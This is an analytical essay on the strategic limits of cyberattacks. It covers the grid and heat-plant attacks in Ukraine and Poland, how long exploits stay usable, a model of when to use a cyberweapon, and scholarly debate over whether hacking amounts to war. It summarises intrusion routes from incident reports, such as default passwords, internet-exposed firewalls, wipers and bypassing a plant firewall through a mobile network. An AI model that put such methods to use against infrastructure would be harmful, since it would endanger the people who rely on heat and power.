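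Preparation had become much faster. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have developed the part of the attack aimed at the grid in as little as two months, and they think it could do the same against other makes of control system. They also found that the attacks had become narrower. In 2015 and 2016 the hackers combined several kinds of disruption, such as disabling backup power and wrecking communications devices, whereas in 2022 they only sent commands to open breakers. Mandiant suspects that the pace of war encouraged this. The change fits Maschmeyer's claim that attackers who work faster achieve weaker effects. But long preparation isn't always necessary, because a group that has attacked grids for years can reuse what it has learned.

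### Poland, 29 December 2025

Three years later, hackers attacked energy sites in Poland, a NATO member, during freezing weather and snowstorms. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company that was apparently just a convenient target. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers demanded no ransom and tried only to destroy.

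Each wind or solar farm connected to the grid through a substation. Companies usually leave such substations unstaffed and manage them remotely. The hackers got in through firewalls that were exposed to the internet and required only a password. Many devices inside still had their factory-set passwords. The hackers corrupted or erased the software on controllers, partly with automated tools, and disabled protective relays at two sites. They gave other devices unreachable network addresses to delay repairs.

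The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating electricity. The hackers had enough access that they might have been able to stop generation too. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if it had lost all 30 farms at once.

The attack on the heat and power plant followed a long infiltration, with suspicious activity in its network dating back to March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. On 29 December the hackers launched a wiper on more than 100 of the plant's computers. Security software detected it changing decoy files, placed there to catch such programs, and stopped it. The hackers tried a modified version later that day, which also failed. At the manufacturing company they used a different wiper, which CERT Polska believes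 was largely written by an AI model. Its method of destroying files seems to have been chosen for speed but was slower than overwriting them completely.

A second heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, fared worse. In January, the Polish prime minister's office mentioned attacks on two such plants in *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026), but the details emerged only in August, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The hackers started from a compromised wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with energy sites. Through it they reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password. This route bypassed the plant's own firewall, which they tried and failed to break through.

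The hackers spent about a week exploring the plant's network. At around 7 a.m. on 29 December, they stopped the controllers that ran a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set passwords to lock the operators out. About half an hour later, while the hackers were still in the network, the operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of their programs. Customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

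Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. An attacker trying to frighten Poland into a concession would have gained nothing from this success, because the victim did not know it had been attacked.

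A senior Polish minister described the danger differently, saying that the country had come "very close" to a blackout affecting almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. That figure matches the number of customers served by the larger heat plant. Losing heat in such weather would have been a serious emergency for them, but it would not have collapsed the national grid, and CERT Polska ruled out such a collapse from the attack on the farms.

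Investigators also disagreed about who was responsible. The security companies ESET and Dragos blamed Sandworm, with ESET basing its conclusion on the malware. CERT Polska found some resemblance to Sandworm's tools but thought it too slight to prove anything. It gave more weight to the hijacked servers and routers used in the attack, which overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Dragonfly, but it left open whether Sandworm also played some part. American authorities link Static Tundra to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16 in July 2026. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. If the FSB was responsible, a group previously known for spying on energy companies had turned to sabotage.

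### Caracas and a British generator

Two cases reported in 2026 are harder to assess. In the first, much of Caracas lost power on 3 January as American forces arrived to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise", and former officials and security experts saw signs of a military cyber operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). But Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* points out that photographs and videos show serious physical damage to at least three substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that the public does not know whether Cyber Command caused the disruption, gathered intelligence or did both. So the blackout cannot yet be attributed to hackers alone, and in any case it supported a raid by soldiers.

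In August, British newspapers reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small power generator for four days, according to Power Technology's *Iran-backed hackers shut down UK power plant for four days* (2026). The shutdown lasted much longer than the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, but a national grid can easily replace the output of one small generator. The greater worry, which Townsend (2026) also raises in *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*, is repetition. Britain gets part of its electricity from many small sites, and hackers might be able to attack others in the same way.

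### Would a more automated grid recover as fast?

Ukraine's quick recoveries depended on having breakers that could be closed by hand and enough people who knew how to close them. A company that has cut its field crews, or replaced its old switchgear with equipment that needs working software, would probably take longer. In 2015, three companies had to restore about 30 substations between them. A company with few crews and hundreds of substations to visit could need days. Poland's unstaffed wind-farm substations have this problem, because somebody has to travel to each one to replace a ruined controller.

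Automated equipment can also recover in ways that old equipment cannot. Operators at the smaller Polish heat plant did not have to run their turbine by hand because they could reload the controllers' programs from copies. This works only if the intruders have not destroyed the copies. SANS and E-ISAC advised utilities in 2016 to keep trusted copies of their control programs and firmware locked away, and to plan for attacks that damage equipment. Backups do not help when the hardware itself is ruined. The hackers in Poland damaged the controller they had entered through so badly that a factory reset could not revive it, and the companies in Ukraine could not repair their communications devices in 2015.

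No attacker has blacked out a large, highly automated grid, so any estimate of the effects is partly a guess. A similar attack on such a grid would most likely mean a slower recovery, perhaps days instead of hours, and engineers would restore the most important lines first. To keep a country dark for months, an attacker would have to destroy transformers or generators faster than the owners could replace them. Sandworm's attempt on the relays in 2016 was a step in that direction, and it should worry grid operators more than anything else in the Ukrainian record.

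### Hackers, missiles and drones

On 10 October 2022, Russia attacked Ukraine's electricity supply with hackers and missiles. The blackout that Mandiant investigated coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Sandworm may have had its attack ready about three weeks earlier and waited for the right moment, though Proska and colleagues lacked the evidence to say that Russia had coordinated the cyberattack with the missile strikes.

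The miss
ile damage was harder to repair. Engineers can close a breaker that a hacker has opened, but if a missile burns out a transformer, they have to find, transport and install a replacement, possibly under further attack. Russia has relied mainly on missile strikes ever since. On 3 November 2026, Ukrenergo described that day's strikes as among the largest on the energy system since the full-scale invasion began (Чиренко, 2026, *В "Укренерго" заявили про одну з наймасштабніших атак на енергетику*).

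A month later, pro-Russian hackers attacked Kyiv's electricity distribution company during prolonged power outages in the city. They replaced its website's homepage with a propaganda image, according to *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026). Residents use the site to find out about outages, so the attack was a nuisance, but Russian strikes had cut the power. The hackers belonged to an activist group less capable than Sandworm, so their attack is weak evidence of what the Russian state can do at its best.

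Fear of retaliation might explain why states have not attempted a cyber Pearl Harbor in peacetime, but Ukraine's defences better explain Sandworm's modest results there after February 2022. Russia was openly bombing power stations, so it had little reason to spare the grid from its hackers. Ukraine's engineers had been through two blackouts and had foreign help. A country without that experience might suffer more from the same attack.

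Hacking also gives a government options that missiles do not. A missile strike on a Polish heat plant would have risked war with NATO, but Britain and the EU responded to the cyberattack on the plant with sanctions, more than six months later.

Cutting the power has a poor record of forcing surrender, though, even when it is done with explosives. Russia has been striking Ukraine's grid for more than four years, and Ukraine is still fighting. Hackers working alone would have to cause a longer and wider blackout than those strikes have, or choose a victim with less at stake. A government defending a distant ally rather than fighting for its own survival might give in sooner.

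## Can a cyberweapon be used more than once?

A cyberweapon is software built to disrupt or damage a computer system, usually by exploiting a flaw in it. An attacker can copy it for free, but many writers argue that it works only once. The attack reveals the flaw, the victim fixes it, and the maker of the flawed program sends the fix to everyone else who uses it. A single attack may therefore make every copy of the weapon useless, whereas firing one missile doesn't disable the others.

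If cyberweapons don't stay effective for long after they are used, a state hoping to cripple an enemy through its computers should save its best ones for a single large attack. But unused weapons can lose their value too, because somebody else may find the flaw first. Lidestri (2022), in *Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling*, calls this risk obsolescence and the short life of a weapon after use perishability. Since obsolescence is a reason to attack soon and perishability is a reason to wait, the best time to attack depends on how large each risk is.

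A cyberweapon can sometimes still work after its first use. Hall and Rowe point out in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* that the victim first has to notice the attack, find the flaw and analyse the weapon to learn how to recognise it. Then somebody has to create and install a patch. Any of these steps can take a long time. Investigators needed more than three months to understand the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant.

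### How long an unused exploit lasts

Because governments keep their cyberweapons secret, people argued for years with little data about whether the weapons could be reused. The best evidence comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so the collection is a reasonable stand-in for part of a state's arsenal.

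Three analysts recorded when the group had found each flaw, then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists for signs that an outsider had found and published it. They had good enough dates to calculate lifespans for 127 exploits, which lasted 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the stockpile. Many software companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who report flaws, but one researcher told RAND that bug bounties had never foiled the researcher's plans.

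These lifespans may be too long, because a software company can fix a flaw without announcing it, and the analysts would then have counted an exploit that no longer worked as still working. The group also withheld 20 to 30 of its most sensitive exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the collection is small and perhaps unusual. The collection also shows how often the public finds the same flaws as a secret group, but a government would most like to know how often its rivals find them. Exploits the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

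A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, found much shorter lives. It examined 233 flaws from 2014 to 2022. The median life was 82 days for desktop operating systems and 167 days for industrial control systems, though the second figure is based on only eight flaws. Home routers and similar equipment had the longest median, at 1,169 days.

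The two studies measured different things. Tierney and colleagues counted from the last major software update before the flaw became known, although the flaw itself may have been older. Nearly three quarters of their cases came from a Google list of zero-days that had been detected in attacks, whereas most of BUSBY's flaws were still unknown to the public when RAND examined them. Together, the studies suggest that an exploit can last for years if its owner keeps it secret, but often only for months once somebody attacks with it. These figures predate the AI systems that now search software for flaws, so exploits probably stop working sooner today.

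### Weapons that outlive the patch

A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the National Security Agency, used a flaw in Windows network file sharing. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to use.

In May 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments link to North Korea used the EternalBlue exploit in WannaCry, a worm that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. In late June, Russian military hackers used it again in NotPetya, data-destroying malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. By then, Microsoft's patch was more than three months old, and WannaCry had made the flaw widely known. NotPetya also spread using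 stolen passwords, so it could reach patched computers.

Software flaws are often repaired slowly. Ablon and Bogart mention Conficker, a Windows worm that was still on nearly a million machines six years after its discovery. Industrial equipment takes even longer to repair, because installing an update may mean stopping a plant. Tierney and colleagues found that makers of industrial control systems issued minor updates every 178 days on average, compared with every 20 days for mobile phones. Sandworm exploited outdated control software to cause a blackout in Ukraine in October 2022. The single-use argument is therefore weakest for industrial equipment, which a cyber Pearl Harbor would have to attack.

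Even so, a cyberweapon is a poor choice for a decisive attack once the flaw it exploits has been patched. WannaCry worked wherever people had not installed an update, and its makers had little control over where that was. An attacker who needs to stop a particular army or power grid cannot count on the target being unpatched. There is also a risk that missiles don't carry, since America's adversaries used EternalBlue against America's allies once the exploit was public.

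### What an attack uses up

After an attack, the attacker can lose its access to the victim's network as well as its exploit. The victim may close the route the intruders took, change passwords and rebuild machines. Defenders can take the same steps if they find the intruders before an attack, as American agencies have tried to do with Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group hidden in infrastructure networks.

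Surprise is harder to replace than code or exploits. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies military cyber forces, said in the Hear This Idea episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons* that if Iranian centrifuges began to fail again, engineers would immediately suspect a cyberattack. During Stuxnet, they blamed themselves, and some lost their jobs. The Americans and Israelis would not regain that surprise even if they wrote entirely new code with new exploits.

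However, an attacker keeps much of what makes it dangerous after using a cyberweapon. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Smeets considers people the most important of these, according to an American University review of his book *No Shortcuts*. An attack may ruin an exploit, but the staff keep their skills and their knowledge of the target. Sandworm attacked Ukraine's grid repeatedly and, as Smeets notes, improved its techniques as it came to understand the grid better.

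Skilled people can also replace a lost exploit fairly quickly. After finding a usable flaw, BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn it into a working exploit. A complex exploit may combine several flaws, and if the victim fixes one, the attacker may be able to substitute another. *Cyber Warfare*, a paper that treats a cyberweapon as one part of a larger system, adds that an attacker who can still communicate with the weapon can update it after deployment. Stuxnet's makers lost that ability when Iran cut the worm off from their servers.

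Some attacks need no exploit. The investigators of Ukraine's 2015 blackout saw none, and the hackers in Poland relied heavily on default passwords. Criminals often do without exploits too. In a 2025 report, Verizon attributed only about 20 per cent of data breaches to them, according to arunninghacker's *Exploits Were Never the Point*. But criminals can look for an easy victim, while a state attacking a well-defended military network may have no way in except a zero-day.

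Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that a cyberweapon's lifespan depends on the attacker and the defender as well as on the flaw it exploits. He concludes that short lifespans favour great powers, which can afford to keep replacing the weapons they lose. Tierney and colleagues estimated that keeping at least five weapons working for five years would cost $125 million to $375 million. This estimate is rough because it uses the prices that one company publicly offered for exploits, but a large military could easily pay that much, while a small one might struggle.

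A cyber force that never attacks keeps its exploits secret but gets little practice. Smeets told the Hear This Idea podcast that some countries forbid their cyber commands to operate in peacetime, which makes it harder for the commands to recruit, train and keep good people.

### When to attack and when to wait

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the choice between using a weapon and saving it into a mathematical model. Each year the attacker sees how much is at stake in the current dispute, but knows only the likelihood of different stakes in later years. The model uses four quantities:

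- Persistence, P, is the chance that a weapon left unused this year will still work next year.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that a weapon used this year will still work next year.
- The discount factor, w, is the value today of one unit of gain next year.
- V is the value of having a working weapon, counting all its likely future uses.

Suppose that the stakes this year are s. If the attacker uses the weapon, it gains s now and has a chance S of keeping a weapon worth V next year, so the total is s + wSV. If it waits, it gains nothing now but has the better chance P of keeping the weapon, which is worth wPV. Attacking is therefore worthwhile when s is at least

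T = w(P − S)V.

Under this formula, the attacker should use the weapon when the immediate gain is at least as large as the future value it expects to lose by revealing the weapon. The formula follows directly from Axelrod and Iliev's first equation, but they do not print it. Instead, they compare the weapon's value at different thresholds and choose the best one.

V and the threshold T depend on each other, so they have to be solved together. If the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then V(1 − wP) = (1 − T)²/2. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the stakes exceed the threshold, counting years below it as zero. The table uses w = 0.9.

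| P (unused weapon survives) | S (used weapon survives) | Value V | Threshold T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

These values of P and S are realistic. If the risk of discovery is constant, an unused exploit with an average life of 6.9 years has an 87 per cent chance of surviving each year, close to the first row. Exploits that BUSBY bought lasted 1.4 years on average, which gives a chance of about 49 per cent, close to the second row. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which gives a used exploit about a 31 per cent chance of surviving a year.

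In the first row, the attacker ignores the least important 44 per cent of disputes. In the second, it ignores only 13 per cent, because there is little reason to save a weapon that will probably stop working soon. Finding and fixing flaws before anyone attacks therefore encourages attackers to use weapons early, in smaller disputes, rather than save them for one large attack. Fixing flaws faster only after an attack has the opposite effect. If S falls to zero while P stays at 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.51. If both fall, as in the last row, the threshold still ends up well below its starting value.

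The model also helps explain why states use computers to spy far more often than to destroy things. A spy who goes unnoticed can use the same exploit again, so S is high and the threshold is low. Smeets likewise suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states use them less often than espionage tools.

### Waiting for a war

Axelrod and Iliev show that rare, very high stakes, such as those of a war, make it worth waiting longer to use a cyberweapon. Suppose that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a war in which the weapon is worth 100, while the stakes in other years still fall between 0 and 1. With P = 0.9 and S = 0.3, the threshold rises to about 5.4, so the attacker saves the weapon for a war. With P = 0.5, the threshold is only about 0.67, so the attacker also uses the weapon in the most important third of ordinary disputes.

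Even the longer-lasting weapon will probably stop working before a war starts. If each year it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and war has a 2 per cent chance of starting, the chance that war comes while the weapon still works is only about one in six. A state that wants to stay ready to launch a major attack therefore has to keep finding new flaws for as long as it waits.

Axelrod and Iliev tested their model on four cases, but these are weak tests because nobody can measure the stakes as the attacker saw them. For example, Axelrod and Iliev explain Iran's hurried attack on Saudi Aramco by supposing that Iran badly wanted to show it could respond to Stuxnet. Almost any attack would fit the model if researchers could judge its stakes afterwards in this way.

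Axelrod and Iliev were more willing to call China's 2010 halt on rare earth exports a mistake, although it did not involve hacking. China stopped exporting the metals, which are used in electronics, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. Japan released him within three days. Axelrod and Iliev argued that China had wasted a powerful weapon on a small dispute, because its customers would now find other suppliers. But China still dominated the trade in 2025, when it restricted exports again during a dispute with the United States. As with EternalBlue, not everyone had fixed the weakness after it became known.

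The model leaves out the attacker's ability to build a replacement and the skill it gains from each attack, both of which would favour earlier use. It also leaves out retaliation, except as something the attacker might subtract from its expected gain, and assumes the defender's behaviour does not change in response.

The model's most important omission for a cyber Pearl Harbor is that it covers only one weapon. An attacker who uses many on the same day gives the victim no time to learn from the first before the others strike. Using one early could also expose the rest, because researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw, others search the same code for more. Both are reasons to hold weapons back for a single large attack. But if the plan needs 20 different weapons, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of still working after a year, the chance that all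 20 will is only 12 per cent. The attacker would need plenty of spares and a way to check, without alerting the victim, which weapons still worked.

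## Why do some scholars treat cyber operations as spying and sabotage, not war?

Some scholars think that states that hack each other are mostly spying and committing sabotage, so these states should expect the results that spies and saboteurs get, which are sometimes valuable but seldom settle a conflict. These scholars consider it a mistake to describe cyberweapons in the language of war, as writers on the subject usually do when they talk of arsenals, first strikes and battlefields.

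### Rid's test for an act of war

In 1993 John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" The best-known reply, Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), argued that cyber war had never happened, was not happening then and was unlikely to happen in future.

Rid argues that an act of war must be violent, instrumental and political in purpose. Violent, for him, means at least potentially lethal, and instrumental means that the attacker uses force to make the enemy do something. He reviewed the known cyberattacks case by case and found none that met all three criteria on its own. He classed all the politically motivated ones as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stuxnet broke machines without killing anyone, so it counts as sabotage. Stealing a defence ministry's files is espionage, and undermining people's trust in their government is subversion.

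This argument is of limited use for judging a cyber Pearl Harbor, because an attack can fail Rid's test and still be decisive. Suppose hackers froze a country's banks for months and its government gave in. If nobody died, Rid might not call it war, but the attacker would have won. An attack could also pass the test by killing ten people for a political purpose, without deciding the conflict. Rid did establish that the attacks known by 2012 were new versions of old activities. His forecast is weaker because it assumes that attackers will keep doing much the same things.

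Rid took his title from *The Trojan War Will Not Take Place*, a 1935 play by Jean Giraudoux in which a Trojan commander tries in vain to prevent the war. Arquilla replied in *Foreign Policy* with "Cyber War Is Already Upon Us".

### A contest without a winner

Rid classified single attacks, but Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who had just spent a year at the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, was more interested in the rivalry behind them. Rovner (2019) argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* that states in cyberspace behave much as rival spy services always have. They race to collect and use better information than their opponents. They secretly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances, and they sabotage each other's capabilities. They also put assets in place to help them gather intelligence if a war begins.

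In a military contest, states display their forces to deter enemies and reassure allies, and if they disagree about who is stronger, they can find out by fighting. A war also has to end, and a lasting peace requires both sides to understand the new balance of power. In an intelligence contest, success means keeping the other side uninformed, and the contest can go on indefinitely.

It is therefore hard to tell who is winning. Rovner asks readers to imagine seeing everything two rival intelligence services had stolen. They could tell which service had collected more and which had broken into harder targets, but they still would not know which one understood its material better, or whether its political leaders had listened. Stealing a weapon's design, for example, is much easier than building the weapon from it.

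Chesney, Smeets and colleagues debated Rovner's idea in *Policy Roundtable* in 2020. The two editors concluded that if he is right, governments will have to redefine success, because victory is not achievable. Under Rovner's own modest standard, a state does well if it gains an information advantage without creating new dangers for itself.

Rovner also doubts that cyber operations can force anyone to concede, since victims have proved surprisingly tolerant of them. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, but thinks states can deter these because such attacks take a great deal of time, money and organisation and would provoke a ferocious response. A cyber Pearl Harbor would therefore fall outside the contest he describes. His theory fits what states do every day, but for the extreme case he relies on the attacker's fear of retaliation, which might weaken in a war.

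Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, objected that Rovner had underrated the importance of scale. Secrecy has always kept intelligence work small, because a larger conspiracy is more likely to leak. Yet before the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg could reach millions of Americans through false social media accounts. Warner thinks operations this large have become something different from espionage and covert action.

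Lindsay defended the intelligence view in the same debate. He agreed that scale matters but argued that deception works the same way when more people do it. He also thought that Cyber Command had its own reasons to prefer military language. Early leaders of the American air force claimed that bombing could win wars without the army or navy. This helped them build an independent service, though bombing often achieved less than they had promised. In Lindsay's view, Cyber Command's talk of strategic effects serves a similar purpose. That is a fair warning about motives, but Warner might be right about scale regardless of who employs him. The contributors split almost evenly over whether cyber conflict is an intelligence contest.

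### What each step of an attack costs

Rovner described the contest but did not explain why sabotage in it achieves so little. Maschmeyer's explanation starts from the idea that hacking is a kind of subversion. He uses the word more broadly than Rid, to mean secretly exploiting a system's weaknesses and turning it against its owner. For example, a spy might take a job in a factory, wreck the machinery and make it look like an accident. A hacker might do the same through the factory's computers.

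Subversion is attractive because it is cheap. The attacker uses the victim's own equipment to do the damage and needs no army. But the attacker then depends on a system that somebody else built and can change at any time. Maschmeyer divides subversion into four steps.

Hackers begin by looking for flaws in the system. This often takes months, because they have to learn how the system works and notice something its designers missed. They also have fewer shortcuts than human spies, who can blackmail a guard or break down a door. If an exploit fails, a hacker can't use threats or physical force on the program.

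Next, the attacker has to exploit a flaw without being noticed. If the victim discovers the intrusion, it can delete the malicious software, fix the flaw or disconnect the machine, which usually ends the operation. Bombers, by contrast, can continue their attack after the enemy has seen them. Avoiding discovery slows hackers down and limits what they can safely try.

The attacker then has to control enough of the system to do serious harm. Maschmeyer measures an attack's intensity by how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it hits. Increasing either usually requires wider access, which gives the victims more chances to notice. Suppose each organisation an attacker has entered has a 1 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion before the attack, independently of the others. With 10 victims, the chance that nobody notices is about 90 per cent. With 100 it is 37 per cent, and with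 500 it is less than 1 per cent. One discovery need not stop the attack, however. The Ukrainian power companies noticed intruders months before the 2015 blackout and did nothing.

Finally, the attacker has to keep control long enough to produce the intended effect. Hackers usually understand only the parts of a system they have studied, so the rest may react in ways they did not expect. The attack may then fail or do far more than they wanted.

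The Morris worm is an early example of a program doing more than its author intended. In November 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a small program that would copy itself from computer to computer. Maschmeyer describes it as a harmless tool for mapping the network. To avoid running several copies on one machine, the program checked whether each computer already had one. But an administrator could keep the worm out by making the computer falsely report a copy, so Morris had the program install itself anyway one time in seven. He had badly underestimated how often the copies would run this check, and they accumulated until machines slowed to a halt.

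Maschmeyer writes in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (2021) that the Morris worm shut down most of the early internet. That is probably too strong, since the usual rough estimate is 6,000 machines, or about a tenth of those connected. But Morris could not predict what the worm would do on a network of other people's computers, even though he wrote all of its code. A state could test its code more thoroughly, as Stuxnet's makers did with real centrifuges, but no one can build a full copy of another country's networks to practise on.

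### Choosing between speed, intensity and control

These difficulties produce what Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma. He argues that, other things being equal, an attacker who improves speed, intensity or control will tend to lose some of the other two. He defines speed as the time from the start of an operation to its effect, and control as the attacker's hold over both the target system and the effects.

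An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so it makes more mistakes and has to settle for easier victims. To do great damage, it has to break into more systems or better-protected ones, which is slow and risks discovery. Precise control takes more preparation, and the attacker may have to limit the number of targets to avoid hitting the wrong ones.

Increasing any two of speed, intensity and control makes the third harder to achieve. A fast, intense attack will probably fail or escape the attacker's control, while a fast, well-controlled one is likely to be too weak to matter. An attack that is both intense and well controlled may take years, as Stuxnet did. Maschmeyer allows for rare "unicorn" cases, in which the hackers are exceptionally skilled and lucky.

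He tested the theory on five Russian operations against Ukraine, using technical investigations, leaked Russian documents and interviews with 23 people in Ukraine. His results were as follows.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, restored before the vote | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Negligible |
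| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation shut down for up to 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | An estimated 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, GDP about 0.5 per cent lower | Significant |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims in several countries, with temporary disruption | Negligible |

He uses the election attack as an example of haste. Ukraine called a presidential election at short notice in March 2014, so the hackers had only a couple of months to prepare. On 21 May, four days before the vote, they disabled the election commission's computers. A group called Cyber Berkut, a front for Russian military intelligence, boasted that it had destroyed the commission's network. But the hackers had overlooked the commission's backups. Staff used them to restore the system, and the election went ahead.

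NotPetya and BadRabbit, both from 2017, make a better comparison because Sandworm carried out both attacks with largely the same code. NotPetya spread by itself and got out of control, reaching 65 countries, including Russia. For BadRabbit, Sandworm made the encryption reversible and relied on people clicking on a fake software update. This gave the hackers more control, but the attack had little effect.

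Maschmeyer judged an attack's strategic value by whether it shifted the balance of power or helped Russia pull Ukraine away from the West. NotPetya's only strategic value was that it weakened Ukraine's economy. It had no measurable effect on the country's political course, so even the most successful of the five operations was far from decisive.

The table is good evidence that these attacks achieved little, but a less convincing test of the trilemma. Maschmeyer rates the 2016 grid attack as more severe than the 2015 one because of the damage it might have done, although it caused a shorter blackout. If he had rated the attacks by their actual effects, the 2016 attack would have rated lower on intensity despite its longer preparation, much of which went into the 2015 attack.

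BadRabbit raises similar problems. Maschmeyer dates its preparation from about September 2016, before he thinks work on NotPetya started. But if the hackers reused NotPetya's code, one could count from that attack in June 2017, which gives about four months. BadRabbit would then have been quicker to prepare than NotPetya, and the extra control would not have slowed the hackers down. Calling the attack well controlled is also strange when 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia. The Russian infections may have been a decoy, as Sandworm had already broken into its important Ukrainian targets by another route, but nobody outside the group knows.

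### "Unpeace" and the slow accumulation of power

Other scholars think Maschmeyer and Rovner are looking for the wrong kind of success. Kello had already argued that cyberweapons matter because they allow harm short of war. In his 2017 book, *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*, he called the resulting condition between war and peace "unpeace".

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, went further in what they call cyber persistence theory. They argue that because networks constantly connect rivals, a state can keep exploiting its opponents' weaknesses, and one that holds back will lose ground. No single operation needs to achieve much, because the operations in a long campaign can together shift power. Cyber Command adopted a similar idea in 2018 under the name "persistent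 engagement", which means confronting hostile hackers continually instead of waiting for a major attack.

China's theft of industrial and military secrets is probably the best candidate for such a campaign. One stolen design changes little, but thousands over 20 years might help a country catch up with its rivals. Rovner agrees that China has tried to reduce its military disadvantages this way, though he thinks the results have been mixed. It is very hard to tell how much of China's progress came from stolen secrets rather than its own research and investment.

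In *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, Maschmeyer (2022) found no sign of such an accumulation in Ukraine. Russia had spent years trying to weaken the country through hacking, propaganda and other subversion. If that had worked, he argued, Russia would not have needed to invade. This argument is reasonable for Russia's campaign but does not apply well to China's. Sabotage has to change what the victim can or will do, but a thief can benefit from stolen designs even if the victim carries on as before.

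If Fischerkeller and Harknett are right, cyber operations matter much more than Maschmeyer thinks. But their theory gives little reason to expect a cyber Pearl Harbor. They describe gains that build up over years and the victim may barely notice, while a decisive attack has to disable the victim or force it to concede.

The two sides also disagree about why cyber conflict has stayed so mild. Fischerkeller and Harknett think rivals have worked out tacit limits on what they do to each other. Maschmeyer thinks the more likely reason is that cyber operations are hard to carry out. This is the most important disagreement for anyone trying to predict a large attack. If states have been holding back, they could do much worse once they had enough at stake, but if they have already been doing roughly what they can, war would make less difference. Peacetime hacking can't settle the question because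 its mildness fits both explanations.

### Healey's objections

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who twice worked on cyber policy at the White House, suspects that states have been holding back. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, suggested that Maschmeyer's theory rests on evidence from more peaceful times, and that a government afraid of losing power might take much greater risks. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that willingness to take risks does not remove the practical difficulties. A state that gives up all restraint still has to find flaws, stay hidden and control the result, and aiming for more damage makes each harder.

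Healey accepted that attackers have to trade speed, intensity and control against each other. He had made a similar point in 2013, writing that cyberattacks so far had been either widespread but brief or lasting but narrow. But he doubted that subversion was the reason for these trade-offs. American bomber commanders planning raids on Germany in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. If ordinary warfare involves the same trade-offs, finding them in cyber operations does not show that hacking is subversion.

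Maschmeyer answered that a bomb's explosive power depends on physics and stays the same whether or not the enemy knows it is coming. An exploit, however, may become useless as soon as the victim fixes the flaw. He overstates how predictable bombing is, since bombers in that war often missed their targets by miles. But he is right about the main difference, which is that a hacker, unlike an air force with its own bombs, depends on access that the victim can take away.

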